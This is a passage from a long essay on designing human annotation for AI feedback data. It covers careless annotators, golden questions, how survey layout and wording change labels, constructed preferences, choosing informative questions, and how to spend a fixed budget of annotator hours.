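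If random clicks take almost no time, an annotator with a commitment rate of 0.7 gets through 1.43 times as many items, and the information lost per hour falls from half to about a third. A developer who pays by the item still loses half.

Asking annotators to mark passages might also make them read more carefully. If that raised their commitment rate from 0.7 to 0.9, the same arithmetic suggests that their verdicts alone would carry 69% more information. A rise from 0.70 to 0.73 would be enough to make up for the 9% of extra time in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. But if marking tires annotators and the rate falls by a similar amount, that would reduce the information gained per hour by as much as the extra time does.

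The model's assumption that careless answers favour neither side is often wrong. Some people always choose the left-hand option, and random scores pull average ratings towards the middle of the scale. If careful annotators give a prompt an average harm score of 10 out of 100, and 30% of the scores are random numbers with an average of 50, the overall average rises to 22.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found shifts of about this size in real data. When they removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently, average harm ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of filter can therefore change the results substantially, but the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, since the people removed may also have held different views from those who remained.

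Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that random answers don't always come from laziness. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness. An annotator who carefully reads two replies to "hello" may also have no preference between them, and paying for more effort won't change that.

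### When careless answers look reliable

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, which is how strongly a person's answers to related questions go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with an average correlation of r, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Suppose annotators score an answer on five qualities, and careful scores have an average correlation of 0.3 between qualities, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68. If 20% of the annotators instead pick one number and give it to all five qualities, their scores are perfectly correlated. This raises the average correlation to 0.44 (if their scores are otherwise spread like everyone else's) and alpha to 0.80, so the careless answers make the data look more reliable.

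Hamby and Taylor (2016), in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, tested for this effect by randomly assigning students and paid online respondents to survey formats meant to differ in difficulty. They found that satisficing made the measures look better than they were. A student thesis, *Tired of Survey Fatigue?*, instead found lower reliability for questions placed later in a long survey. The results could conflict because respondents took different shortcuts. If the careless 20% in the example above had answered each question at random instead of repeating a number, the average correlation would have fallen to 0.24 and alpha to 0.61.

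Agreement between annotators can mislead in the same way. If two annotators each pick the better answer 75% of the time, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.25. Suppose each then saves effort by choosing the longer answer on an independently chosen random half of the items. If length is unrelated to quality, their accuracy drops to 62.5%, and each verdict carries 0.05 bits instead of 0.19. Yet their kappa rises to 0.31 because they now share a rule, so a developer who monitored only agreement would think the work had improved.

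### Repeated items

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways to measure a commitment rate. One is to have an expert judge some of the same items and count how often the annotator agrees. But people legitimately prefer different answers, so a disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was careless. For three of the four preference datasets they studied, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 of each annotator's labels, even under ideal conditions. If annotators produce 1,000 labels a week, the developer might as well pay the experts to annotate instead.

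The alternative is to show annotators some items twice and see whether they give the same answer. The probability that they do is

$$P(\text{same answer}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1 - \delta)$$

where δ measures how unstable a person's preferences are even when they take care. At δ = 0.1, a fully committed annotator repeats 95% of their choices, and one with a commitment rate of 0.7 repeats 81.5%. With 100 repeated items, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.09. An expert check of the same precision would need about 21 times as many items if the annotator and the expert each have a 75% chance of preferring the same answer.

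Most of that advantage depends on stable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side only 68% of the time after three days. If all were careful, δ was 0.64, and repeated items need only about half as many checks as an expert does. If some were careless, δ was lower, and we can't tell from the repeats alone how much of the inconsistency came from carelessness and how much from changing preferences.

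Repeating a pair also won't reveal that an annotator is using a consistent shortcut. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass. One who always clicks on the left will pass too, unless the developer swaps the two answers the second time. Annotators may also remember a striking pair and give the same answer, which makes them look more careful than they were.

### Hidden test questions

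Developers can instead mix in questions with known answers, which researchers call golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions need a clear answer and should look like ordinary items. To find candidates, they used a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer and kept the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets, over 90% of the most confident tenth of predictions matched the human labels.

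They then tested these questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Some annotators received hidden golden questions, and others received items with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining items between annotators who got every test question right and those who got at least one wrong. The gap was larger with the hidden questions. Annotators can spot an instruction without reading either answer carefully, so passing that test is weaker evidence of how carefully they did the rest.

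Requiring a perfect score also excludes some careful annotators. If a careful annotator gets each golden question right 97% of the time, they have a 74% chance of a perfect score on ten questions. An annotator with a commitment rate of 0.7 has a 15% chance, and one who always guesses has a 0.1% chance. Allowing one mistake would keep 97% of the careful annotators and still exclude 53% of those with a commitment rate of 0.7.

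Because golden questions have clear answers, an annotator who skims can often get them right. Golden questions therefore detect strong satisficing better than weak satisficing, which does most of its harm on close pairs, where the deciding fault may be in the last paragraph of a response. Liu, Cai and colleagues show mathematically that when a bonus depends on passing a threshold, a rational annotator reduces their effort until they are only just likely to pass.

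The equivalent test for span annotation is a planted error. Developers should check the marks rather than the scores, because Kocmi and colleagues' ESA annotators often lowered the score of a damaged translation without marking the damage. Planted errors don't catch people who mark too much, like the hotel-description workers whose marks were wrong more than half the time. To catch them, developers also need to include some texts that experts have found free of errors and count the marks on them.

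## How does the layout of the question change the answers?

Even careful annotators can answer differently when a developer rearranges the questions. Survey researchers have known this about questionnaires for decades. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether the government should allow them.

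Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that developers should borrow from survey research, because annotators and survey respondents both read a question and pick from a set of answers. They note that a survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and then ends. Annotators instead answer the same few questions about a long series of similar items, usually not about themselves, and often decide when to stop. A badly designed question does more damage in annotation than in a survey because it affects every item.

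Surveys and training data also have different purposes. A survey estimates how many people hold a view, so a layout that lowers the share of "yes" answers by five points biases the estimate. Training data is used to teach a model to tell items apart, so the same drop matters less if the remaining "yes" answers still go to the right items. Comparing chatbot answers is closer to a survey than most labelling is, because annotators are often asked for opinions, and wording and order affect opinions more than they affect answers about facts.

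### Rating qualities or ranking them

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, compared ratings with rankings. It randomly gave people different versions of a question about 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some people picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. Others rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

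Rankings and ratings gave nearly the same results on average. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the 973 parents in the sample, gives a rank correlation of 0.966 between the two sets of averages. Honesty came first in both. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, also found the same overall order but different patterns among individuals. Parents who ranked independence higher tended to rank obedience and good manners lower, whereas parents who gave high ratings to one of these sets of qualities tended to give high ratings to the other too (a correlation of 0.68).

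Both patterns come partly from the method. Some people rate everything highly, which makes all the ratings rise and fall together. In a ranking, moving one quality up pushes another down. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin describe a common assumption that the relationships between values should be the same whichever method researchers use. The results are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

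The report also tested how well education, income, occupation, race and religion predicted where parents stood between independence and obedience. These explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings. If the variables are roughly normal, the rankings shared 0.42 bits of information with the parents' backgrounds and the ratings shared 0.23, a ratio of 1.8. But the report cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating. If that is right, the ratings provided about 1.6 times as much information per minute.

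A full ranking probably takes longer than picking the top and bottom three, but it would be the better use of time if it took less than 1.8 times as long. However, the test favoured rankings, because the researchers chose predictors that had worked in earlier studies, which used rankings. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, concluded the opposite, that ratings are more valid.

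Developers face the same choice when they ask about separate qualities of an answer. An annotator asked for the best and worst of five qualities in answer A would probably name friendliness as the best and accuracy as the worst. But the annotator would also have to name a "worst" quality for a flawless answer, so the developer couldn't tell a flawed answer from a flawless one. A compromise is to have people name the best and worst first and then rate all five. In surveys of personal values, this spread the ratings out more than rating alone did.

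### Putting words on the scale

Survey researchers usually recommend scales with five to seven points, which fits the finding that longer scales add little. They also have to decide how many points to label. *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design* includes a question about political issues with a label for each of its five points, from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Another question, about defence spending, has seven numbered points with labels only at the two ends.

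*Survey Research*, a 1999 review by Krosnick, lists the effects of verbal labels on rating scales among the field's surprising findings. In annotation, such labels probably help mainly by reducing differences in strictness between annotators. A label such as "one step is wrong" leaves annotators less to decide than a bare 3, which they have to interpret for themselves.

Labels could make each rating much more informative without taking extra time. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the true quality of answers, 0.8 for annotators' random errors and 0.6 for differences in their strictness. Each rating then carries 0.5 bits. If labels removed the differences in strictness entirely, each rating would carry 0.68 bits.

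Labels don't stop people from using only the top of the scale, though. The parents' survey had a phrase for every point, and the average parent still rated all 13 qualities as important. Chatbot annotators also give mostly high scores, so developers could use more of the points to separate good answers, with labels such as "correct but padded" and "correct and concise".

### Tick all that apply, or yes or no?

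To find out which of several faults an answer has, a developer can ask annotators to tick every fault that applies in a list, or to answer "yes" or "no" for each one. Eckman and colleagues say that survey respondents give better data with yes-or-no questions, because they have to consider every option. Eye-tracking studies show that people don't read all the options in a tick-all list, and many pick one or two reasonable ones near the top. The disadvantage of yes-or-no questions is acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes" whatever the question is.

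In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators saw a list of 19 reasons for disliking a passage and ticked all that applied. If they stopped reading partway down, the reasons near the bottom would appear rarer than they are. Asking about each reason separately would take too long. With about nine disliked passages per pair of answers, an annotator would have to answer nearly 180 questions. At two seconds each, that would take six minutes and almost double the time per item. Shuffling the list for each annotator would take no extra time and would spread the missed ticks over all the reasons.

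### Five layouts for labelling tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the choice of layout affects models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech, which attacks a group, and for offensive language. A tweet could be both. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts and up to 50 tweets, and collected three sets of labels per tweet for each layout.

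In one layout, annotators saw "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" listed on a single screen. In two others, they answered two questions about each tweet on consecutive screens, with a different question first in each layout. In the remaining two, they answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the tweets again for the other.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random tweet with the label than to a random tweet without it.

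| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive / hate | ROC-AUC, offensive / hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% / 69.0% | 0.846 / 0.806 |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% / 70.4% | 0.866 / 0.803 |
| Two screens, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% / 68.1% | 0.862 / 0.800 |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% / 70.1% | 0.857 / 0.801 |
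| Two passes, offensive first | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% / 69.6% | 0.863 / 0.794 |

Annotators applied both labels least often when they saw everything on one screen. Compared with the two-screen layout that asked about hate speech first, the share of tweets they called offensive was 7.2 percentage points lower and the share they called hate speech was 2.8 points lower. Hate speech came first in the one-screen list, so we would expect this pattern if some people ticked the first label that fitted and moved on. Kern and colleagues consider that explanation, but they can't distinguish it from the possibility that seeing both labels together makes people separate them more sharply. They regret not including a one-screen layout with the list reversed.

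The two-screen layout produced better models on three of the four measures in the table, but the one-screen layout had the best ROC-AUC for hate speech. Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly superior, whereas Eckman and colleagues say that the two-screen layout produced better models and present the experiment as a clear case of a survey finding that carries over to labelling. Kern and colleagues' figures for a second type of model don't settle the question, because the balanced-accuracy columns repeat BERT's ROC-AUC scores, apparently by mistake.

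Higher rates don't necessarily mean more accurate labels either, since acquiescence would also raise them, and the tweets have no agreed correct labels. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues describe, annotators called 40.0% of tweets offensive when the questions were on one screen, and 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order, when they were on two. Splitting the questions there lowered the rate instead of raising it. The safest conclusion is that layout changes the labels in ways that are hard to predict.

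Training models on the labels removed some but not all of these differences. For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.60), while models trained on them agreed much more (0.75 to 0.84), probably because the models averaged out random errors. For offensive language, models trained on labels from the four split layouts agreed at 0.86 or above, but the model trained on one-screen labels agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75, so the layout seems to have created a bias that the model learned.

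The layout of the test labels mattered as well. Models tested against one-screen labels scored lower on offensive language and higher on hate speech. They didn't do better when the training and test labels came from the same layout. A developer who redesigns the annotation screen between two versions of a benchmark could therefore mistake the effect of the new screen for progress. Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels in several layouts, which protects against this and doesn't have to take more annotator time.

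We have no annotation times from the experiment, so we can't compare the layouts by the hour. It compared equal numbers of tweets from each layout, but the split layouts required up to 100 screens per annotator, while the single-screen layout required up to 50. Annotators using the two-pass layouts also had to read every tweet twice. When the researchers trained models on small samples, they needed more data to reach an acceptable score with hate-speech labels collected in the second pass. They suspect fatigue but didn't test for it.

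### Grids

A grid puts several questions in rows with the same answer options across the top. It saves space and clicks, but makes it easy to choose the same option all the way down. Survey researchers call this straightlining, and Eckman and colleagues note that it is most common in grids.

An annotator who rates answer A for accuracy, completeness, clarity, friendliness and length might give it a 4 on all five because it made a good impression. The accuracy rating would then not reflect the overnight soak, the fault the developer most needs to know about.

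Survey researchers sometimes correct for people who rate everything highly by subtracting each person's average from their ratings. This works when parents rate the 13 qualities in a child, because the question is which ones matter most to each parent. But if developers did this with the five ratings of a single answer, they would also remove the difference between an answer that is good in every respect and one that is bad in every respect. They should instead subtract the annotator's average over many answers.

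### "Don't know"

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Others think having no opinion is a legitimate answer, and that forcing people to choose produces noise. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding the option can change survey results dramatically.

A "don't know" option seems to matter less in labelling. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, half of the annotators had this option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels barely changed. In another study, annotators could flag a label as uncertain. They did so more often for the types of text that a model also had more trouble with, so the flags pointed to items that were really difficult.

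Whether a "don't know" option increases the information depends on how annotators use it. Suppose an annotator has no idea about 20% of pairs and is right 80% of the time on the rest. If they have to guess, their overall accuracy is 74%, and they provide an average of 0.17 bits per pair. If they say "don't know" exactly when they have no idea, the average across all pairs rises to 0.22 bits, because the developer can discard the pairs they would have guessed on. The gain disappears if they also skip about 22% of the pairs they could have judged.

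Annotators also need separate buttons for "don't know" and "about equal". An annotator who thinks the two pan answers are equally useful gives the developer information about the gap between them, but one who has never owned a cast-iron pan and can't tell whether soaking is harmful does not. If both have to press the same button, the developer can't tell whether the answers were close or the annotator didn't know enough to judge them.

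### Three layouts for the pan answer

A developer who wants to know how good answer A is could ask for one overall rating, five ratings in a grid, or five ratings on separate screens. Reading the answer takes about 126 seconds. The table is based on an assumed 3 extra seconds for each rating and 2 extra seconds for each separate screen. The last row is for annotators who go through the whole batch once for each quality, as in the two-pass layouts.

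| Layout | Seconds for answer A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 129 | Doesn't show what was wrong |
| Five ratings in a grid | 141 | Invites the same number in every row |
| Five ratings on separate screens | 151 | Earlier questions may affect later ones |
| Five passes through the batch | 645 | Requires reading the answer five times |

Separate screens take 7% longer than a grid, so they need to yield 7% more information to match the grid's information per hour. Since information grows roughly with the square of the commitment rate, raising that rate from 0.90 to about 0.93 would be enough. That seems achievable if even a few annotators are straightlining. For a 20-word tweet, which takes about 6 seconds to read, separate screens would take 31 seconds instead of the grid's 21, so they would need to yield nearly 50% more information.

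The estimate of 3 seconds per rating may be too low. When Collins and colleagues asked people separate questions about images, each question took 23 seconds on average. Five questions at that speed would bring the total for answer A to 242 seconds, 1.7 times as long as the grid takes. Some of that time would presumably improve the answers, but nobody has measured by how much.

The wording of the separate questions matters too. Respondents rarely read instructions or click on links to definitions, according to Eckman and colleagues, so a question such as "Would any step damage the pan?" will probably work better than a rating for "accuracy" with a definition behind a link. Examples should also vary, because if the only example of a factual mistake is a wrong date, annotators may overlook a harmful instruction. The order of the questions can also change the answers, so the developer should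 shuffle the questions between annotators.

### Are some preferences made up on the spot?

Layout matters more when annotators have no settled opinion to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue is often the case. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever they happen to notice, whereas RLHF assumes that they already have a preference between outputs and that the question captures it. The same person may choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher. People also respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

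Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types. Behind a "non-attitude" there is no opinion at all. A constructed preference reflects real considerations, but different ones on different occasions. A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. Only the remaining type, a genuine preference, is what developers think they are collecting. To tell the types apart, the researchers propose four tests of consistency, which for the pan answers could look like this:

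| Test | What the developer does | What an inconsistent result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Shows the same pair again a week later | No real opinion |
| Wording | Asks "Which answer is better?" and later "Which answer do you prefer?" | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swaps the positions of A and B | Satisficing |
| Across items | Checks whether the annotator also dislikes digressions in other answers | No settled view on digressions |

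None of these would reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean kind, because each annotator may be consistent.

The researchers applied the tests to existing data. In PRISM, a set of conversations that people rated from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once and the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, they examined three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the reworded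 request at 0.

These examples don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers classified only the inconsistent cases, so 25 out of 44 isn't the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. The classification was also partly circular. The researchers identified non-attitudes mainly by judging that nobody could have a real preference about the content, and then reported that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings were non-attitudes.

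Their broader estimates probably overstate the inconsistency. They report that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. But only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs in the main analysis involved identical replies, and people have good reason to score different replies differently. In a follow-up check, the conflict rate was about 54–55% whether the prompts were identical or only loosely similar, as we would expect if most conflicts came from differences between the replies.

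The measured rate of inconsistency also depends on the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues count a difference of 15 points as inconsistent because it is about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. In a normal distribution centred on zero, 32% of values are more than one standard deviation from zero, however small that standard deviation is. They found a rate of 36% in PluriHarms.

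Inconsistent ratings can still be useful. Random errors with a standard deviation of about 15 points would put 16.7% of repeated ratings more than 30 points apart. If the true harm of prompts varies with a standard deviation of 30 points, a rating with errors of that size still carries 1.16 bits. Such errors wouldn't explain a swing from 100 to 0, but those swings may be rare enough to filter out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can use.

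One objection to models of random error is that they miss the main problem, which is that inconsistent annotators err in one direction. Annotators with less consistent harm ratings also rated prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. If the errors do lean one way, collecting more ratings won't cancel them out. However, part of this correlation may come from the ends of the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and someone who gives every prompt exactly 100 would look perfectly consistent. A filter based on this measure could therefore keep annotators who give every prompt the same rating and remove those who distinguish between prompts.

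The effect of wording on harm ratings is the hardest part of the argument to dismiss. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app had almost identical average ratings, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. For the two reactor prompts, the averages differed by 15 points. More annotators would average out the disagreement about the app but not the gap for the reactor, which could reflect a real difference in harm if the two prompts weren't equivalent. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and there were only three such pairs.

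Developers can use the tests without accepting the whole argument. Swapping the positions of two answers takes no extra time, and repeating a small set of items would show which questions get stable answers. It makes sense to test layouts mainly on questions of taste. Whether an annotator enjoys a paragraph on the history of cast iron may depend on what the previous question asked, but an annotator who knows that soaking rusts iron should object to a soaking step in any layout.

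## How should a fixed budget of annotator hours be spent?

A developer with a fixed number of annotator hours has to decide which questions to ask, about which outputs, and how many people should answer each one. The most systematic work on these decisions comes from robotics, because a robot's owner will tolerate only a few dozen questions.

### Choosing the next question

The learner keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far. For each possible question, it estimates the information gain and adjusts it for the annotator time the question takes. It selects the question with the highest adjusted gain, gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the annotator's answer, and repeats the process.

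If a learner thinks correctness and friendliness are equally likely to be users' top priority, it gains 0.53 bits from comparing the two pan answers. For 60-word versions, we assume that the annotator picks the correct one 80% of the time if correctness matters most and 20% if friendliness does. We also assume that answer A gets a thumbs-down with probability 80% or 30%, depending on which matters most. The times assume that reading takes 315 milliseconds per word and clicking takes one second.

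| Question | Expected information gain | Time | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare A and B | 0.53 bits | 253 s | 7.6 |
| Thumbs up or down for A | 0.19 bits | 127 s | 5.4 |
| Compare 60-word versions of A and B | 0.28 bits | 39 s | 26 |

The short pair clearly yields the most information per unit of time. If the annotator picks the correct version, the probability that correctness matters most rises to 80%. Another question of the same kind would then yield only 0.18 bits, so the learner has to recalculate the yields after each answer.

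In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) instead subtract a penalty for each question from the information it yields, which requires an exchange rate between bits and time. If we assume one bit is worth 20 minutes of work, the long comparison scores 0.53 − 0.21 = 0.32 bits and the short one 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25, so subtracting favours the long comparison. Dividing information by time is the better rule for a fixed budget, because the 214 seconds saved by choosing the short comparison are enough for five more short questions.

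Subtracting the value of the annotator's time from the value of the information a question is expected to yield helps the learner decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the learner should stop once this difference is not positive for any question. Answers partly repeat one another, so the learner can't expect a question to become more informative after others have been answered.

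Dividing by time steers the learner towards short answers, and a reward model trained mostly on those may judge 400-word answers badly. The developer can avoid this by fixing the share of long answers in advance and applying the rule separately to each length.

### Choosing the kind of feedback

The same calculation applies to choosing between protocols. In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot could ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes-or-no verdict on one attempt. When all four were assumed to take equal effort, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a task without demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching. If the robot had to start from the same position every time, further demonstrations added little, because they would all look nearly the same.

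Fitzgerald and colleagues then assigned costs of 20, 15, 10 and 5 to the four kinds of feedback. With these costs, the robot asked more yes-or-no questions, and in one task it asked them from the start. Averaged over the tasks, the robot got better results when it chose the kind of feedback afresh each time than when it relied on any single kind.

These costs are only examples, and INQUIRE oddly divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration has a cost of 20 and a yes-or-no verdict has a cost of 5, but log 20 is only 1.86 times log 5, so INQUIRE penalizes the demonstration less than twice as much. The ranking also depends on the units. The short comparison in the table above takes 0.65 minutes, and the logarithm of 0.65 is negative, so with costs in minutes, a question that takes less than a minute would come last. A developer with a budget in hours should divide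 by the time itself.

The simulated teachers also gave perfect answers. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that an imperfect demonstration may still be good enough to learn from, whereas a mistaken yes-or-no answer is the opposite of what the person meant. Questions that are quick to answer would probably do less well with real annotators than they did in simulation.

All of these methods look only one question ahead. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that considers a whole series of tasks. A robot packs objects into bins and can ask a person to teach it a skill, state a preference or do the task. Teaching takes effort once but helps with every similar object afterward, so the planner weighs that effort against the later savings. Compared with the best alternative, this reduced costs by 12–20% in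 simulations and by 23% on a real conveyor. Writing guidelines can help a developer in a similar way. An hour spent deciding how annotators should weigh a factual error against a friendly tone produces no labels, but it could make thousands of later ones more consistent.

### Easy questions and explained questions

Expected information gain already favours questions that people can answer confidently. Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference between these questions and those chosen by an older method, which considers only how unpredictable the answer is. They recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method.

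Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In separate simulations, adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers. The study doesn't give a gain per hour, because it fixed the number of questions and had participants rate ease, but easier questions are unlikely to take longer.

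Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also told people what to focus on. Their simulated robot arm carries a mug of coffee and should keep it upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and a person. Earlier demonstrations had neglected one of these goals, and the researchers tested two remedies. In one, the learner discarded what the demonstrations implied about the neglected goal, so its questions concentrated on it. In the other, the researchers named the goal in an explanation and asked people to focus on it.

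Twelve participants tried all four combinations, with ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Both remedies significantly improved the robot's learned reward function, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload (p = 0.002 for both), but participants had no clear preference for having explanations, and one said they liked balancing the goals themselves.

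The researchers made the task easier than it would be in practice by telling the learner which goal the demonstrations had neglected and telling participants what the robot should achieve. The results therefore show that explanations help people convey a goal they have been given, but not whether they help people express their own preferences. In the simulations, discarding the misleading evidence improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The 30.8% in the abstract is the largest gap in any single configuration. When the demonstrations had neglected only one goal, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then shrank, because someone who attends to one goal reveals nothing about how to weigh it against the others.

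For the pan answers, asking annotators to check whether any step would damage the pan should produce better information about harmful steps, but it would hide whether users would forgive a small mistake in a friendlier answer. Developers should therefore use such instructions for known weaknesses and collect overall verdicts without them.

### Which answers to pair

Developers who collect comparisons often pair outputs at random. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated several alternatives. The simulations gave 100 items hidden true values, generated noisy comparisons, and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the true values. The baseline fits a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of random pairs. Borda–Copeland counts wins after comparing every item with every other, which takes 4,950 comparisons. Swiss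 InfoGain works in rounds, like a chess tournament, and pairs items whose comparison is hardest to predict from earlier results.

Swiss InfoGain did best over most of the range from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. Borda–Copeland clearly overtook it only above 15,000, and random pairs did so only above 17,500. Random pairs needed 20,000 comparisons to match Borda–Copeland.

The result for small budgets is more doubtful. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain, using about 550 comparisons, beat the correlation of 0.96 that Borda–Copeland reached with 4,950. Each item then appears in only 11 comparisons. A calculation from the simulation's choice model, including ties, shows that no method could get much above 0.94 with so few comparisons, however well it chose the pairs. Elsewhere they say that Swiss InfoGain needed just under 2,500 comparisons, and the savings they claim, 83% and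 86%, match that figure. With 2,500 comparisons, a correlation above 0.96 is possible.

Even then, the advantage over random pairs looks too large. In this simulation, a perfectly matched pair gives about twice as much Fisher information as a random one, so 2,500 ideal comparisons should give as much information as about 5,000 random ones, not 17,500. The random-pair baseline may have been weak. Careful pairing probably saves at most half the comparisons, and a smaller share of annotator time if close pairs take longer to judge.

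Pairing near-equals and asking easy questions serve different goals. Swiss InfoGain measures how far apart the items in a fixed set are, and comparisons between close items reveal the most about small gaps. Bıyık and colleagues want to know which qualities people value, so their best question is one that people with different values would answer differently, and each with confidence.

For chatbots, Swiss InfoGain is best suited to ranking a fixed set of models. A reward model has to score answers outside its training data, so pairs that cover many prompts are more useful for training it than precise values for 100 items. Because Swiss InfoGain works in rounds, annotators may also have to wait while the program chooses the next batch.

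### More items or more annotators per item

Each new annotator has to read the item from the beginning, so a second verdict on a pair usually takes as long as a first verdict on another pair, but it normally provides less information. If annotators are right 75% of the time, three comparisons of three different pairs provide 0.57 bits in total. Three comparisons of the same pair provide 0.45 bits if the developer keeps the split of votes, and 0.37 bits if the developer keeps only the majority verdict.

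Real labels also lose value as an item collects more of them. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra labels improve predictions of a panel's answers in three collections of emotion labels. The first extra label on an item improved the prediction by 0.84, 0.83 and 0.26 bits, and the second by 0.32, 0.27 and 0.10, about a third as much. When the objective was to cover many items, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer of them at all 15 budget settings, significantly so at 14.

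For test data too, it is usually better to label more pairs once each than fewer pairs several times. If labels are right 75% of the time, a true 10-point accuracy gap between two reward models shrinks to 5 points. The majority of three such labels is right 84% of the time, which gives a gap of 6.9 points. But collecting three labels per pair leaves a third as many test pairs, so the standard error grows by 73% while the measured gap grows by only 38%.

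Some tests need many raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the mix of items and raters that gives reliable significance tests on a limited budget. When the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one dataset and from 9 to 20 for another. These figures are for a test based on mean absolute error, which presumably needs an accurate average for every item.

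A strict annotator is strict on every item, so the number of annotators matters even when each item has only one label. If strictness varies between annotators with an assumed standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average rating from three annotators has a standard error of at least 0.35, however many items they judge. With 30 annotators, this minimum falls to 0.11. Developers should divide the items among many annotators, as long as training each of them doesn't take too many hours.

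*K$\alpha$LOS finds Consensus* (2026) reported that, for marks on images, a measure of consensus rose steeply with the first few raters and only slightly beyond six to eight. The measure was noticeably lower when raters formed two large groups with different conventions. Collecting several labels on a small random share of items would reveal such groups, such as two that disagree about whether a history of cast iron belongs in the answer.

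### What AI help saves

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 marked likely errors in each translation before annotators saw it. Annotators then removed, changed or added marks and gave the usual ESA score.

| | ESA | ESA with AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per error span | 71 s | 31 s |
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s |
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
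| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between annotators' scores (rank correlation) | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Planted error marked | 56% | 71% |
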